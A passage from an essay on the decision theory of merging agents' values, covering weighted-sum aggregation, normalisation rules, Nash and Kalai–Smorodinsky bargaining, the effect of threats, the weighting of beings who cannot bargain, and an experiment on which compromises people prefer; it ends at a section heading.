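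Agents that can rewrite themselves could also all adopt the joint function without building anything new. They would need a way to confirm that everyone had done so, perhaps with the help of a trusted third party. Dai suspects that this process would stall once only two merged groups were left, since no third party would remain.

The argument applies only to agents whose values someone can write down, weight and inspect. Members of a family firm or a political coalition may agree to a joint programme, but they keep their private aims, so the agency costs remain.

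### Compromise instead of a fight

Merging can also replace a contest that one side would otherwise win outright. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to build the first AGI, which will let the winner control the future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

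The two sides could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add robot animals or simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would rate this outcome at about 60, and they would get it for certain.

Both sides gain because they have diminishing returns. Each can satisfy its most important wishes first, so half the control brings more than half the value. An agent with increasing returns would rather fight. Suppose it values a happy brain by the square of the brain's size. With all the matter within reach, M, it could build a brain worth M². An even chance of winning everything is then worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half of the matter is worth only M²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. He also notes that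 people often refuse money for giving up something they hold sacred, though they may exchange it for something else sacred.

The two movements could compromise without merging their values by signing a treaty. But the winner of the race might face no opposition afterwards, so nobody could make it honour the treaty. If the two sides build the system together and give it a joint function, neither has to rely on the other's promise. Tomasik expects each side's share to reflect its chance of winning the fight, even if that is unfair.

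### Why add the utilities up?

John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) gives the classic argument for combining utility functions by adding them. His theorem has two main assumptions. One is that the preferences of each member, and of the group, obey expected utility theory. This means that each can rank any two prospects, that the rankings are consistent, that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change which is better, and that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. Anyone who meets these conditions ranks prospects by average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

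The other assumption is a Pareto condition. If every member finds one prospect at least as good as another, the group does too, and if some member also finds it better, the group ranks it higher. From these assumptions it follows that the group ranks prospects by a weighted sum,

V = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where Uᵢ is member i's utility function and wᵢ is that member's weight.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this using an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. The group's score is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Suppose Ann likes an apple exactly as much as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, so an apple scores 0.6 on her scale. By the same method, a strawberry scores 0.5 on Bob's scale. The problem is to find the group's score when Ann gets an apple and Bob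 gets a strawberry.

Suppose one coin toss gives either Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, or each of them a coconut. A second toss gives either Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither prefers one toss to the other, so the group must rank them equally. The apple and strawberry together therefore score as much as the apple given to Ann alone plus the strawberry given to Bob alone.

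When only Ann's fruit varies, the group must rank prospects as she does. If giving only Ann a banana scores 0.7 for the group, giving only her an apple scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Giving only Bob a banana must then score 0.3, since giving them a banana each scores 1, and giving only him a strawberry scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The apple and the strawberry together therefore score 0.57. The weights here are 0.7 and 0.3, but the proof doesn't determine them.

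The theorem restricts the group less than it may seem to. A new proof in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) shows that if members' preferences are diverse enough, any consistent group preference over a given menu matches some weighted combination of their utility functions. Some weights may be negative unless the Pareto condition rules that out. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) uses a weaker condition, which requires only that the group be indifferent whenever every member is, so that the group can oppose the wishes of, for example, a sociopath. But nobody would voluntarily join a merger that gave their values a negative weight.

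A group that violates the Pareto conditions only slightly still has a utility function close to a weighted sum. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the violations are no larger than a fixed margin, the function stays within half that margin of a weighted sum.

The assumptions are open to dispute. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics who accept the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but not for gambles, and others who reject expected utility theory. One reason to reject it is fairness. If Ann and Bob both want a prize that they can't divide, a group might prefer tossing a coin to giving the prize to either of them, but no agent that maximises expected utility can strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results.

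In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) came to doubt his earlier view for a related reason. He realised that two rational agents might refuse to merge into a rational agent but agree to merge into an irrational one. If they refuse only because both want a fair chance, they can toss a trusted coin and then build an agent that maximises the winner's utility function.

Geometry gives another reason to expect a weighted sum, without requiring the group to have preferences of its own. Each outcome that two parties could bring about can be plotted as a point, with A's fulfilment on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The set of these points is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The parties can usually make it convex by dividing their budget or tossing weighted coins. If an outcome can't be improved for one party without making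 it worse for the other, it lies on the outer edge of the set. Because the set is convex, a straight line can touch it at that point and leave the whole set on one side. For some weight w between 0 and 1, all points on that line have the same value of w × (A's fulfilment) + (1 − w) × (B's fulfilment), and no feasible outcome has a higher value.

Without convexity, an option may not maximize any weighted sum, even if every move away from it hurts someone. Suppose the only options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), where the first number is A's fulfilment and the second is B's, and the parties can't mix them. Moving from (0.4, 0.4) to either of the others hurts one party. But if the weights add up to 1, (0.4, 0.4) always scores 0.4, while at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more. If the parties can toss a fair coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1), each expects 0.5, so (0.4, 0.4) is no longer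 a sensible choice.

### When is a smaller weight a loss?

Some people object that merging dilutes an agent's values, because the merged agent gives them less weight than they had before. To see when this is a real loss, suppose A and B each control half of a budget of 1 and can buy three goods. Each unit of x is worth 1 point to A alone, each unit of y is worth 1 point to B alone, and each unit of a hybrid good, h, is worth 0.8 points to A and 0.6 to B. Like the shared good in Forethought's examples, h is neither agent's first choice.

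Acting alone, A spends its half of the budget on x and B spends its half on y, so each gets 0.5. If they merge their values with equal weights, a unit of x or y scores 0.5 on the joint function, and a unit of h scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The merged agent therefore spends the whole budget on h, which gives A 0.8 and B 0.6. A's fulfilment rises by 60% even though its values have half the weight they had before.

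If w is the weight on A, a unit of x scores w, a unit of y scores 1 − w, and a unit of h scores

0.8w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 + 0.2w

The merged agent chooses h over x if w is below 3/4, and h over y if w is above 1/3. A therefore does just as well with a weight of 0.35 as with 0.7, but gets nothing with a weight of 0.33.

The outcome is very different if each unit of h gives only 0.4 points to each party:

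| Weight on A | If h gives (0.8, 0.6) | If h gives (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Only y: A gets 0, B gets 1 | Only y: A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| 0.45 | Only h: A gets 0.8, B gets 0.6 | Only y: A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| 0.50 | Only h: A gets 0.8, B gets 0.6 | Any mix of x and y scores the same |
| 0.55 | Only h: A gets 0.8, B gets 0.6 | Only x: A gets 1, B gets 0 |
| 0.80 | Only x: A gets 1, B gets 0 | Only x: A gets 1, B gets 0 |

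With the poorer h, merging produces no gain to share. However the two spend the budget, their points add up to at most 1, so one can get more than 0.5 only if the other gets less. With equal weights, x and y tie, and slightly unequal weights give one side everything.

This sudden jump depends on the values being linear. If A's utility were the square root of spending on x, and B's the square root of spending on y, a weight of 0.51 on A would raise x's share of the budget only from 50% to 52%.

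Tomasik passes over this difference when he imagines a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser. He adds their values, weighting paperclips 2 and staples 1, and concludes that paperclips should get two thirds of the resources. But if a paperclip and a staple took the same resources to make, an agent that maximised this sum would make only paperclips. The parties would have to write the two-thirds share into their agreement. Even then, as he acknowledges, neither would gain, because each is indifferent between a guaranteed share of the resources and the same chance of winning them all.

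A good that is valuable overall can still leave one party worse off. Suppose each unit of h gives A 0.9 points and B 0.3. With equal weights, h scores 0.6, so the merged agent again buys only h, and B drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Spending 60% of the budget on h and 40% on y would give A 0.54 and B 0.58, and both would prefer this to acting alone. That mix is optimal only if A's weight is exactly 7/16, but at that weight spending everything on y is equally good, and would give A nothing.

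*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes this as a general problem. Some outcomes that maximise an agreed weighted sum may give a party less than it could get by walking away. The parties can add a condition that keeps everyone above that level, or adjust their utility functions slightly so that the feasible set has a curved edge and each weighted sum has its maximum at a single point.

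So A should judge a merger by whether it fulfils A's original values better than acting alone would, not by the size of A's weight. By that test, the dilution objection fails when h gives (0.8, 0.6) and both weights are moderate, but it succeeds for B when h gives (0.9, 0.3) and the weights are equal.

An equal merger can also leave A worse off later, as Nora's did when Tom drained his plot. If h becomes unavailable and y slightly cheaper, the merged agent buys only y. If A assigns this probability p, it expects 0.8 × (1 − p) from merging and 0.5 from acting alone, so it should merge only if p is below 3/8.

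The parties could get the same gain by each promising to spend its half on h, but this trade would be a prisoner's dilemma like the one between rival donors. A would get 0.9 instead of 0.8 by secretly buying x, and B would get 0.8 instead of 0.6 by secretly buying y. An equal merger removes this temptation, but a trade lets A take back its half if h disappears, so the better choice depends on whether cheating or losing h is the greater risk.

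### Averaging again when someone joins

Mergers are harder to arrange fairly when they happen one after another. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, considered a coalition that averages its joint utility function with each newcomer's. Two founders start with a weight of 1/2 each. When a third agent joins, it gets 1/2 and the founders drop to 1/4 each. A fourth would reduce the founders to 1/8 each. Everyone would therefore want to join as late as possible.

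The coalition could remove this incentive by taking a fresh average of all its members' functions whenever someone joins. Demski's objection is that this penalises newcomers who already care about the others. Suppose A and B have merged, and each now gives 1/2 to A's original values and 1/2 to B's. C has not joined yet but already gives 1/3 to each of the three. A fresh average leaves C's original values with a weight of

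1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

and the original values of A and B get 4/9 each. If C had cared only about its own goals before joining, all three would have ended up with 1/3.

Another participant in the discussion thought this was the right result. Someone who cares about the other members is partly satisfied when they do well, so the coalition can give less weight to that person's own concerns. This would be a fair answer if C preferred the new weights, but C wanted equal ones. Suppose A, B and C each originally valued a different good, and each good yields the square root of what the merged agent spends on it. With weights of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, the agent spends in the ratio 16 : 16 : 1, and C's good gets about 3% of the budget. By the function C held just before joining, which already gave the others' goods the same weight as its own, this outcome scores about 0.52, lower than the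 score of about 0.58 for an even split.

C would do better to hide its concern for A and B, or to delay acquiring any until it had joined. The coalition could remove this incentive by averaging the values its members had before any of them came to care about the others. An artificial agent might have a record of those values. It is unclear whether people ever had such values, since they care about some others from early childhood.

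### When the parties disagree about the facts

The results so far assume that the parties agree on how likely each outcome is. Critch shows that fixed weights can be a mistake when they disagree. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0.

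If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. No fixed weights give both of them 27. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. With a larger weight she always gets the whole cake, and with a smaller one Bob does. At 1/3 or 2/3 the robot is indifferent between two options, but whichever it chooses, at least one of Alice and Bob expects no more than 20.

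The robot can do better by changing the weights as it learns. Critch proves that if no other plan is better for one party without being worse for the other, the robot must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot has since observed. It must also use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that party's values. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. She now has nine times his weight, so she gets the cake. If they again gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to what the robot observed next, the ratio would rise to 81 to 1. If the parties share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the rule is the same as Harsanyi's fixed sum.

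Dai had suggested in his first post that a merged agent should average its makers' beliefs as well as their utility functions. Alice and Bob's averaged belief would be that red and green are equally likely. With equal weights, the robot would split the cake, and Alice and Bob would each get 20 instead of an expected 27.

The changing weights in effect settle a bet, and the gain from this bet is less solid than the gain from h. Alice does better than 20 only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. No single estimate of the chance makes the bet better for both, so they both want it only because at least one of them is wrong about the chance. An onlooker who thought the colours equally likely would expect each of them to get only 15.

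The rule also requires that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thinks that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should revise her own estimate, or perhaps trade some of her weight for what he knows. Tomasik hopes that very rational agents would have little trouble with factual disagreements, since each would treat the other's opinion as evidence. If he is right, the weights would rarely shift much.

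Over time, the merged agent increasingly favours the values of whoever predicts better. Critch suggests that if a person's mind worked roughly like this, the process might feel like "finding an answer" to a moral question. But a correct prediction about a cake is no evidence that Alice's values are better than Bob's. Bob also has less reason to cooperate once he has lost the bet. Critch and Russell (*Servant of Many Masters*, 2017) therefore think such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties stay willing to uphold them after their bets are settled.

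## How the weights are chosen, and what threats do to them

The mergers discussed so far started from weights the parties had already agreed on. Agreeing on weights is difficult because even "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the parties' utility functions are on a common scale.

### Equal weights on what scale?

A utility function describes only what an agent prefers. If B multiplies all its utilities by 4, or adds 10 to each, the new numbers describe the same preferences, and B will still make the same choice between any two prospects, including gambles.

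In the earlier example, a unit of x is worth 1 point to A, a unit of y is worth 1 point to B, and a unit of the hybrid good h is worth 0.8 points to A and 0.6 to B, so a merged agent with equal weights buys only h. Now suppose B has the same preferences but counts in quarter-points, so that y gives it 4 and h gives it 2.4. The totals are then 1 for x, 4 for y and 3.2 for h, so the merged agent buys only y and A gets nothing. If A counts in quarter-points instead, again with no change in anyone's preferences, x scores 4 and h scores 3.8, so the merged agent buys only x.

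Stretching B's numbers can change which option has the highest total, but adding 10 to all of them can't, because that raises every option's total equally. Anyone who proposes to "average our values" therefore also needs a normalisation, a rule for putting different utility functions on a common scale.

### Normalising by range or by variance

Range normalisation sets each agent's worst available outcome to 0 and its best to 1. A's and B's functions already run from 0 to 1, so this rule leaves them unchanged and the merged agent buys h. Stuart Armstrong took part in a search at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for the best way to weight utility functions. He reports in *Gains from trade: Slug versus Galaxy* (2013) that every weighting had problems and that range normalisation had the most good properties, though he calls it "a very silly one".

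One problem is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose A and B could also spend the budget on z, which would give A −2 points and B nothing. A's function now runs from −2 to 1, so the rule divides it by 3. If we leave out a constant that all options share, h scores 0.8/3 + 0.6 ≈ 0.87 and y scores 1. The merged agent therefore buys only y, and A gets nothing because it strongly dislikes z.

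Range normalisation also rewards exaggeration. Suppose Dora rates three films at 1, 0.7 and 0, and her friends' ratings add up to 1, 1.4 and 0.5. If she is honest, the totals are 2, 2.1 and 0.5, and the group watches her second choice. If she rates that film at 0, her favourite wins by 2 to 1.4.

Variance normalisation rescales each function so that its variance, the average squared distance of its values from their mean, is the same for everyone. This weakens Dora's incentive to push her ratings to the extremes, because doing so raises their variance and so shrinks her scale. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, cites a further argument by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who show that under strong assumptions of ignorance, equal variance gives all parties equal voting power, meaning that each is equally likely to change which option wins. But the variance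 depends on which outcomes are on the list and how likely each one is, so the parties must also agree on these.

Treutlein himself objects that the rule can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal. In his example, if player 1 helps player 2, player 1 loses 1 point and player 2 gains 3. Player 2 has nothing to offer in return, because what it would do anyway is already best for player 1. If we treat all four combinations of their actions as equally likely, the two utility functions have the same variance, so a point counts the same for both. Maximizing the sum then requires player 1 to help, because 3 is more than 1, and player 1 ends up with −1 instead of 0.

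An impartial observer might welcome this, but it is a gift rather than a trade, and an agent that expects to lose from a compromise has no reason to join. Treutlein accepts that parties waste opportunities unless they all maximise the same weighted sum. He argues that they should choose an outcome first and work out the weights from it, rather than normalise first and accept whatever outcome follows.

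### Two ways to pick an outcome

Bargaining theory starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal. For A and B this is (0.5, 0.5), which they get by acting alone. Many deals would be better for both. The efficient ones, in which neither can gain without the other losing, run from (0.5, 0.75) to about (0.83, 0.5).

The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome with the highest product of gains:

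(A's payoff − 0.5) × (B's payoff − 0.5)

Buying only h gives a product of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Each unit of the budget that the parties move from h to y lowers A's payoff by 0.8 points and raises B's by 0.4, so B's payoff is 1 minus half of A's. The product is therefore (a − 0.5)(0.5 − a/2), where a is A's payoff. It is highest when a is 0.75, which gives B 0.625 and a product of 0.03125.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes both parties' gains as large as possible while keeping them in proportion to the most each could gain without pushing the other below 0.5. A could get up to 0.83, a gain of 1/3, and B could get up to 0.75, a gain of 1/4. Their actual gains are therefore in the ratio 4 to 3, with A gaining 0.2 and B gaining 0.15.

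| Rule | Budget spent on h | Budget spent on y | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Nash | 93.75% | 6.25% | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Treutlein defines the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution slightly differently. He takes the most each party can hope for to be its best outcome overall, even if that outcome would leave the other with nothing. A and B could then each hope for 1, and the solution would be (0.67, 0.67).

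Neither bargaining solution depends on the scale each party uses. If B counts in quarter-points, every Nash product becomes four times as large, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Both solutions' outcomes also maximise a weighted sum, as Harsanyi's theorem would suggest, with the same weight of 1/3 on A. But all mixtures of h and y tie at that weight, so the parties have to specify the outcome in their agreement, not just the weight.

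Treutlein prefers the Nash solution. It is the only solution that leaves nobody below the disagreement point, can't be improved for one party without hurting another, doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each party's utility, treats the parties alike, and stays the same when options the parties wouldn't have chosen are removed. If two impatient bargainers take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as the risk of a breakdown between offers approaches zero. Armstrong objects that multiplying utilities makes no intrinsic sense.

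The Nash solution can also leave a party worse off when its options improve. Suppose A and B get nothing without a deal, and can agree on either 0.75 each or 1 for one of them and 0 for the other. The Nash solution gives them 0.75 each. Then a new option becomes available that gives A 1 and B 0.7. Whatever A gets, B could now have at least as much as before, but the Nash solution moves to the new option and B loses 0.05. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this and gives each about 0.77.

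But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives a party more if the most it could have gained is larger. Suppose two people are dividing $2, and the first has no use for more than $1. The Nash solution gives them $1 each. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the first person $0.67 and the second $1.33, because the second could have gained twice as much. Treutlein adds that the axioms behind Kalai–Smorodinsky become contrived when there are more than two parties.

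Both solutions can give too much to a party that contributes little. In another of Treutlein's examples, three parties get 3 each without a deal. Two of them could get 5 each by cooperating, and the third has little to offer them. The Nash solution for all three gives 4.33 to each of those two and 5.67 to the third, so the two would do better without the third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives the largest gain to the party that contributes least.

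### The slug and the galaxy

Powerful parties are unlikely to accept a rule that ignores their power. Armstrong imagines a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that may own one leaf. If a normalisation ignores power, a sizeable part of the galaxy's output will go towards satisfying the slug. Armstrong thinks that even someone who finds this fair should hesitate, because the republic's preferences combine those of countless citizens.

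His alternative scales each party's utility so that 0 is what it gets without a deal and 1 is what it would get if it also controlled all the other party's decisions. The republic would gain one leaf by controlling the slug, and the slug would gain a galaxy by controlling the republic, so both gains count as 1. If the galaxy is worth a billion leaves, and both parties value resources in proportion to their amount, one leaf adds 1 to the republic's scaled utility and a billionth to the slug's. The parties then maximise the sum of their scaled utilities, so the outcome follows the republic's wishes almost entirely.

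In comments on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai, whose posts on merging started from similar sums, pointed out some strange results. Suppose Alice has 11 units of a resource, Carol has 10, and both value it in proportion to its amount. Controlling Carol is worth 10 units to Alice, and controlling Alice is worth 11 to Carol. A unit therefore counts for more on Alice's scale (1/10) than on Carol's (1/11), so Alice gets all 21 units. Another commenter noticed that Alice would then have to refuse a gift of 5 units for herself and 7 for Carol, because accepting it would leave Carol with 17 units to Alice's 16, and Carol would get everything.

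In another of Dai's cases, Alice and Bob have one unit each. Alice would like a second unit as much as the first, but Bob is nearly satisfied, and more resources could raise his utility by only a tenth. The rule therefore multiplies his utility function by 10, and he gets 1.9 of the 2 units. Armstrong agreed with Dai's calculations and replied that any rule that maximises a sum tends to jump to one end when the possible outcomes lie on a straight line. His rule could be limited to deals that benefit both parties, but he expected this to do worse on average.

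### What threats do

The bargaining solutions give each party at least its disagreement payoff, so each party has a reason to lower the other's. Suppose B can credibly threaten to damage A's resources, so that A would get only 0.2 without a deal. The Nash solution now maximises (A's payoff − 0.2) × (B's payoff − 0.5), and moves from (0.75, 0.625) to (0.60, 0.70). The threat changes neither party's values nor the goods they can buy if they agree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves by a similar amount, to about (0.55, 0.72).

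The threat can benefit B even if carrying it out would hurt B. If it would cut B's disagreement payoff to 0.4, the Nash solution is (0.70, 0.65), which is still better for B than the original deal. B gains from making the threat as long as carrying it out would lower B's payoff by less than 0.15. The equal-weight sum gives (0.80, 0.60) with or without the threat, because it doesn't depend on the disagreement point. But B has little reason to accept that outcome if B could get more by making threats.

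John Nash extended his bargaining theory in 1953 to let the parties choose their threats. Treutlein shows that someone may then do worse by bargaining than if both had pursued their own interests. In his example, two players get 3 each if they pursue their own interests. The second player can threaten an action that would leave the first with −3 and itself with 2. If the threatened outcome is the starting point for bargaining, the Nash solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75.

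Treutlein doubts that such threats should count. People often can't commit to an action that would hurt them too, and he thinks it reasonable that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. They would then measure their gains from a point that excludes threats. Armstrong suggests that a threat makes the status quo worse for the other party, while an offer improves it. This distinction works only if the parties know what the status quo is. Suppose B has always helped A for free and now says it will stop unless A pays. This is a threat if B's help is part of the status quo and an offer if it isn't. Armstrong assumes a definite default point exists but leaves open how to find it.

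Caring about something can make a person vulnerable to threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

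In their view, even a small risk that people carry out such threats could wipe out much of the expected gain from trade if harm matters more than benefit or takes fewer resources to produce. For example, if 99 of every 100 units of resources each produce 1 point of good, and the last unit is used to carry out threats and does 100 points of harm, the total is −1.

Extortion can also do damage even if nobody carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. They are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented such threats, or that it would last. They think people should try hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if that means giving up something else of value, but they say they have not studied the problem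 closely. Little has been published on the problem, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

### Who is counted

The result also depends on how many parties there are. Suppose B splits into two copies that have the same values and share B's resources. If each copy counts as a party, B's gain enters the Nash product twice, and the outcome moves from (0.75, 0.625) to (0.67, 0.67). With ten copies it is about (0.55, 0.73). The equal-weight sum changes more abruptly. With three copies, A has a quarter of the total weight, so the merged agent buys only y and A gets nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome doesn't change, because copying affects neither the disagreement point nor the most each party could get.

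Treutlein counts this against Kalai–Smorodinsky. He imagines three parties dividing a surplus of 1, where two share a goal and the third has a different one. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives half of the surplus to each goal. Nash gives two thirds to the shared goal, and Treutlein thinks this is right because each party in effect gets a third. His view is plausible for two people who happen to agree, but less so for an agent that copied itself just before the negotiations. The utility functions are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on utility functions has to treat them alike.

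Large populations raise the same problem. When a country of a billion people merges its values with those of a country of a million, the larger country gets a thousand times the weight if each person counts as a party, but equal weight if each country does.

Some beings cannot bargain at all. The Forethought essay notes that many human groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves, but that chickens, about 200 million of which people slaughter each day, cannot do this. Designers may one day create digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it, though the servitude might still be bad. People who don't exist yet can't speak for themselves either.

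Suppose producing each unit of h does 2 points of harm to hens, and neither A nor B cares. All three rules in the table still put most of the budget into h. If the hens count as a third party in the sum, h scores 0.8 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.6, and the merged agent avoids it. But A and B have no reason of their own to include the hens. A normalised sum can give weight to beings without power, but it doesn't guarantee that the powerful will gain by joining. Bargaining leaves no participant worse off, but it protects outsiders only if a participant already cares about them.

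### Are the weights arbitrary?

If preferences don't determine a scale, critics can object that any choice of weights is arbitrary, and that a merged agent's values depend as much on that choice as on the values being merged.

One reply is that the parties could choose a rule behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which party each will turn out to be. Someone equally likely to be A or B expects 0.70 from the equal-weight sum, 0.6875 from Nash and 0.675 from Kalai–Smorodinsky, so she picks the sum.

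Armstrong defended his rule in a similar way. Suppose an agent has no idea whom it will meet, and a deal that gives it 1/2 and its partner −1/4 is as likely as the reverse. It gains 1/8 on average by accepting both kinds of deal, but nothing if each side refuses deals in which it would lose. Dai replied that agents may know more than this. Suppose Alice has an even chance of meeting someone slightly richer than she is or someone with almost nothing, and all three value resources in proportion to their amount. Under Armstrong's rule, she has an even chance of losing everything or gaining very little. Armstrong agreed that she should prefer another rule, and said that his argument assumed the greatest possible ignorance.

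The veil of ignorance doesn't supply a scale either. The figure of 0.70 averages A's points and B's points, so it depends on how the two kinds of point compare. If B counts in quarter-points, the same person expects 2 from buying only y and 1.6 from buying only h. She must also decide how much risk to take. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) note in *Intuitions of Compromise* that Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both reasoned from behind a veil but reached different rules. Harsanyi favoured the highest expected value, and Rawls favoured making the worst-off as well off as possible. Rawls's rule would give A and B 0.67 each.

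A and B could also draw the weights at random. If A's weight is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, each expects a utility of about 0.58. That is better than no deal, but both would prefer to buy h for certain. The expected results also depend on the scales used for utility. If B counts in quarter-points, which makes its numbers four times as large, A expects only 0.28 on its original scale. Tossing a coin to decide whose utility function to maximise needs no common scale, but it gives A and B 0.5 each on average, the same as no deal.

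A lottery can do better if the parties choose its odds carefully. For example, a 15/16 chance of equal weights and a 1/16 chance of giving B all the weight has the same expected result as the Nash solution. But the parties then have to agree on the odds, which is as hard as agreeing on an outcome.

A more modest reply is that any reasonable weights are better than no deal. In the original example, this holds for every weight on A between 1/3 and 3/4, so the parties could disagree a lot about the right weights and still benefit from agreeing on some. But equal weights made B worse off in the earlier case where h gave A 0.9 and B 0.3, and variance normalisation made a party worse off in Treutlein's example. The claim is true by definition if "reasonable" means that the weights leave everyone better off. Even then, A's payoff could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.83, and threats can change what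 happens without a deal.

### Which compromise do people prefer?

Choosing a rule would seem less arbitrary if most people found the same one fair. Moore and colleagues tested whether they do by asking online participants to advise a local health department. In each question, participants read about three groups of people and three proposals, then chose the proposal they thought was the best compromise. The proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a medical visit, or lengthen people's lives.

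In one question, the first proposal would save the first group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each. The second would save each group $51. The savings add up to $203 under the first proposal and $153 under the second, so a utilitarian sum favours the first. The product of the savings is 10,201 under the first and 132,651 under the second, so the Nash rule favours the second.

In the main experiment, the groups were of equal size and every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. Moore and colleagues generated 19,657 such scenarios and found that the two rules disagreed in only 162. They used 18 of these, each with all four kinds of benefit. Some participants saw a chart in which the sum appeared as an area, others saw one in which the product appeared as a volume, and others saw both charts or neither. There were 102 participants in each condition. Their answers were:

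| Proposal chosen | Area chart | Volume chart | Both charts | No chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 165 (76%) | 145 (67%) | 158 (73%) | 116 (54%) |
| Utilitarian sum | 26 (12%) | 38 (18%) | 24 (11%) | 37 (17%) |
| Neither rule's choice | 25 (12%) | 33 (15%) | 34 (16%) | 63 (29%) |
| Total | 216 | 216 | 216 | 216 |

Support for the Nash proposal was highest with the area chart, even though that chart should have favoured the sum. Many people seem to have found the numbers hard to follow without a chart. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers were for it without a chart, compared with 97 of 132 with the area chart. Moore and colleagues also report that participants preferred the Nash proposals to those that did most for the worst-off group, and to those favoured by a sum with a penalty for inequality.

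The choice of rule matters more often in some problems than in others. When the benefits were random whole numbers from 1 to 101, the two rules disagreed in about 17% of scenarios. In a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, they disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%.

The results are weaker evidence against adding utilities than they appear. Participants saw benefits in dollars, minutes, days and years, and saving $101 may not be worth almost twice as much as saving $51. Moore and colleagues point out that maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the benefits. A utilitarian who thinks each extra dollar matters less than the one before could therefore choose the Nash proposal too. The experiment also avoided the problem of scale, because all three groups received the same kind of benefit in the same units. And every group had the same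 disagreement payoff, so the answers don't show whether people would still favour the Nash outcome if one group had improved its position by threatening another.

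## Adopting other people's values because it pays

An agent can also adopt someone else's values on its own, without bargaining over weights, because it expects others to treat it better if it does. This seems to conflict with the goal-preservation argument, in which an agent judges any change to its values by its current ones. If caring about something new would make it act in ways that better serve its current values, it could apparently act in those ways without changing them.

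Suppose Tom must decide this spring whether to let his damp plot grow wild, and Nora must decide next spring whether to plant her sunny plot for the food bank. As before, swapping would raise her total from 2 pairs of birds to 5, and his from 20 boxes of vegetables to 50. But once birds have nested on Tom's plot, Nora can get 2 more pairs by leaving her own plot wild too. Tom foresees this and plants his plot, so Nora gets only 2 pairs.

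Now suppose Nora really comes to care about hungry families, enough to plant her plot for them next spring whatever Tom does. If Tom can see this, he lets his plot grow wild and 5 pairs nest there. Nora does better by her old values. She could have planted her plot while she still held them, but she wouldn't have when the time came, and Tom knew it. He responds to her values because he can predict from them what she will do.

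### When a change of values pays

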